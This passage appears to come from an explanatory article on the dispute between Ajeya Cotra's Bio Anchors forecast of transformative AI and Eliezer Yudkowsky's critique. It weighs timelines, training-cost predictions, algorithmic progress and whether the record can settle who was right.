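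Yudkowsky is right that a framework that can produce either date is not evidence for one over the other. But people can still use it to find which input they disagree about. Cotra wrote down the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, so later forecasters could find the mistake and measure how much it changed her forecast.

Others in the thread disputed that Cotra's forecast had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky named no year in 2021, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one participant took to mean a median of late 2028. That participant thought Cotra would turn out closer if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, and gave this roughly even odds. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky offered the bet only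 half seriously. Yudkowsky insists that his real answer to Cotra was that nobody knows.

Forecasts can also be too early. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave that about a 6% chance.

Compared with other forecasters, Cotra did well on spending. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* compares Cotra's forecast with those of superforecasters, who are chosen for their good records in forecasting contests. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost about $390 million, so OpenAI passed the superforecasters' figure for 2050 about 25 years early.

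Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with a partial defence. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra was mostly right to bet on smooth, measurable progress, and that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not come. The biggest surprise was the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, but Alexander considers it too small to count as a paradigm change. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for the either-or argument for dates before 2050, because one of its two branches was the early success of deep learning.

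A reply to Alexander on LessWrong says that these reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 was a large advance, yet OpenAI trained it with less than ten times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Yudkowsky's essay supports this reading, because he wrote that even a modest improvement within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut the computation needed by more than half every two years. Recent estimates suggest that algorithms have improved about three times that fast.

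The reply mainly objects to Cotra's method. Multiplying rough guesses can work well. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, the answer probably will be too. According to the reply, including a total that comes mostly from worms shows that her way of choosing guesses had lost touch with reality. Alexander points out that removing the extreme hypotheses hardly changes her median. But the median still depends on the neural-network hypotheses, which may be just as arbitrary.

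### Can the record settle it?

Cotra's defenders cite as vindication her forecasts of spending and hardware, and the plausible date her model gives with one input corrected. Yudkowsky's supporters point out that he called her timelines too long and that most forecasters, including Cotra, have since moved to earlier dates. These points are compatible, but none of them tests the biological estimates, because TAI has not arrived and nobody knows how much computation it needs.

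Older forecasts are just as hard to judge. Yudkowsky says that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted strong AI for about 2010. The hardware Moravec had in mind, a supercomputer that does 10¹³ operations per second, arrived in 2008, but there was still no strong AI. However, readers of the book found that it predicts human equivalence in 40 years, in 2028, which may turn out to be remarkably accurate.

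Yudkowsky also mocked Cotra's median for matching the writer Charles Platt's joke that every forecast puts AI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett checked the joke against a collection of past forecasts and found that it fits poorly unless one excludes dates after 2100. With those excluded, the median forecast was 25 years away. Karnofsky adds that if TAI arrives between 2030 and 2060, "a few decades" was a good answer for most of the time people were giving it.

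Even the arrival of TAI may not settle whether comparisons with biology can date AI. Cotra defined TAI as software that could raise the growth of the world economy to 20% or 30% a year, so people might argue for years about whether it had come. TAI from a large neural network trained with about 3 × 10³⁴ effective FLOP would be a striking success for her central hypothesis, while TAI from a new method to which FLOP "with 2020 algorithms" hardly applied would better support Yudkowsky's view. After most results in between, both could say they were right, because the medians of her hypotheses span more than a dozen orders of magnitude and he said only that such numbers carry little information.
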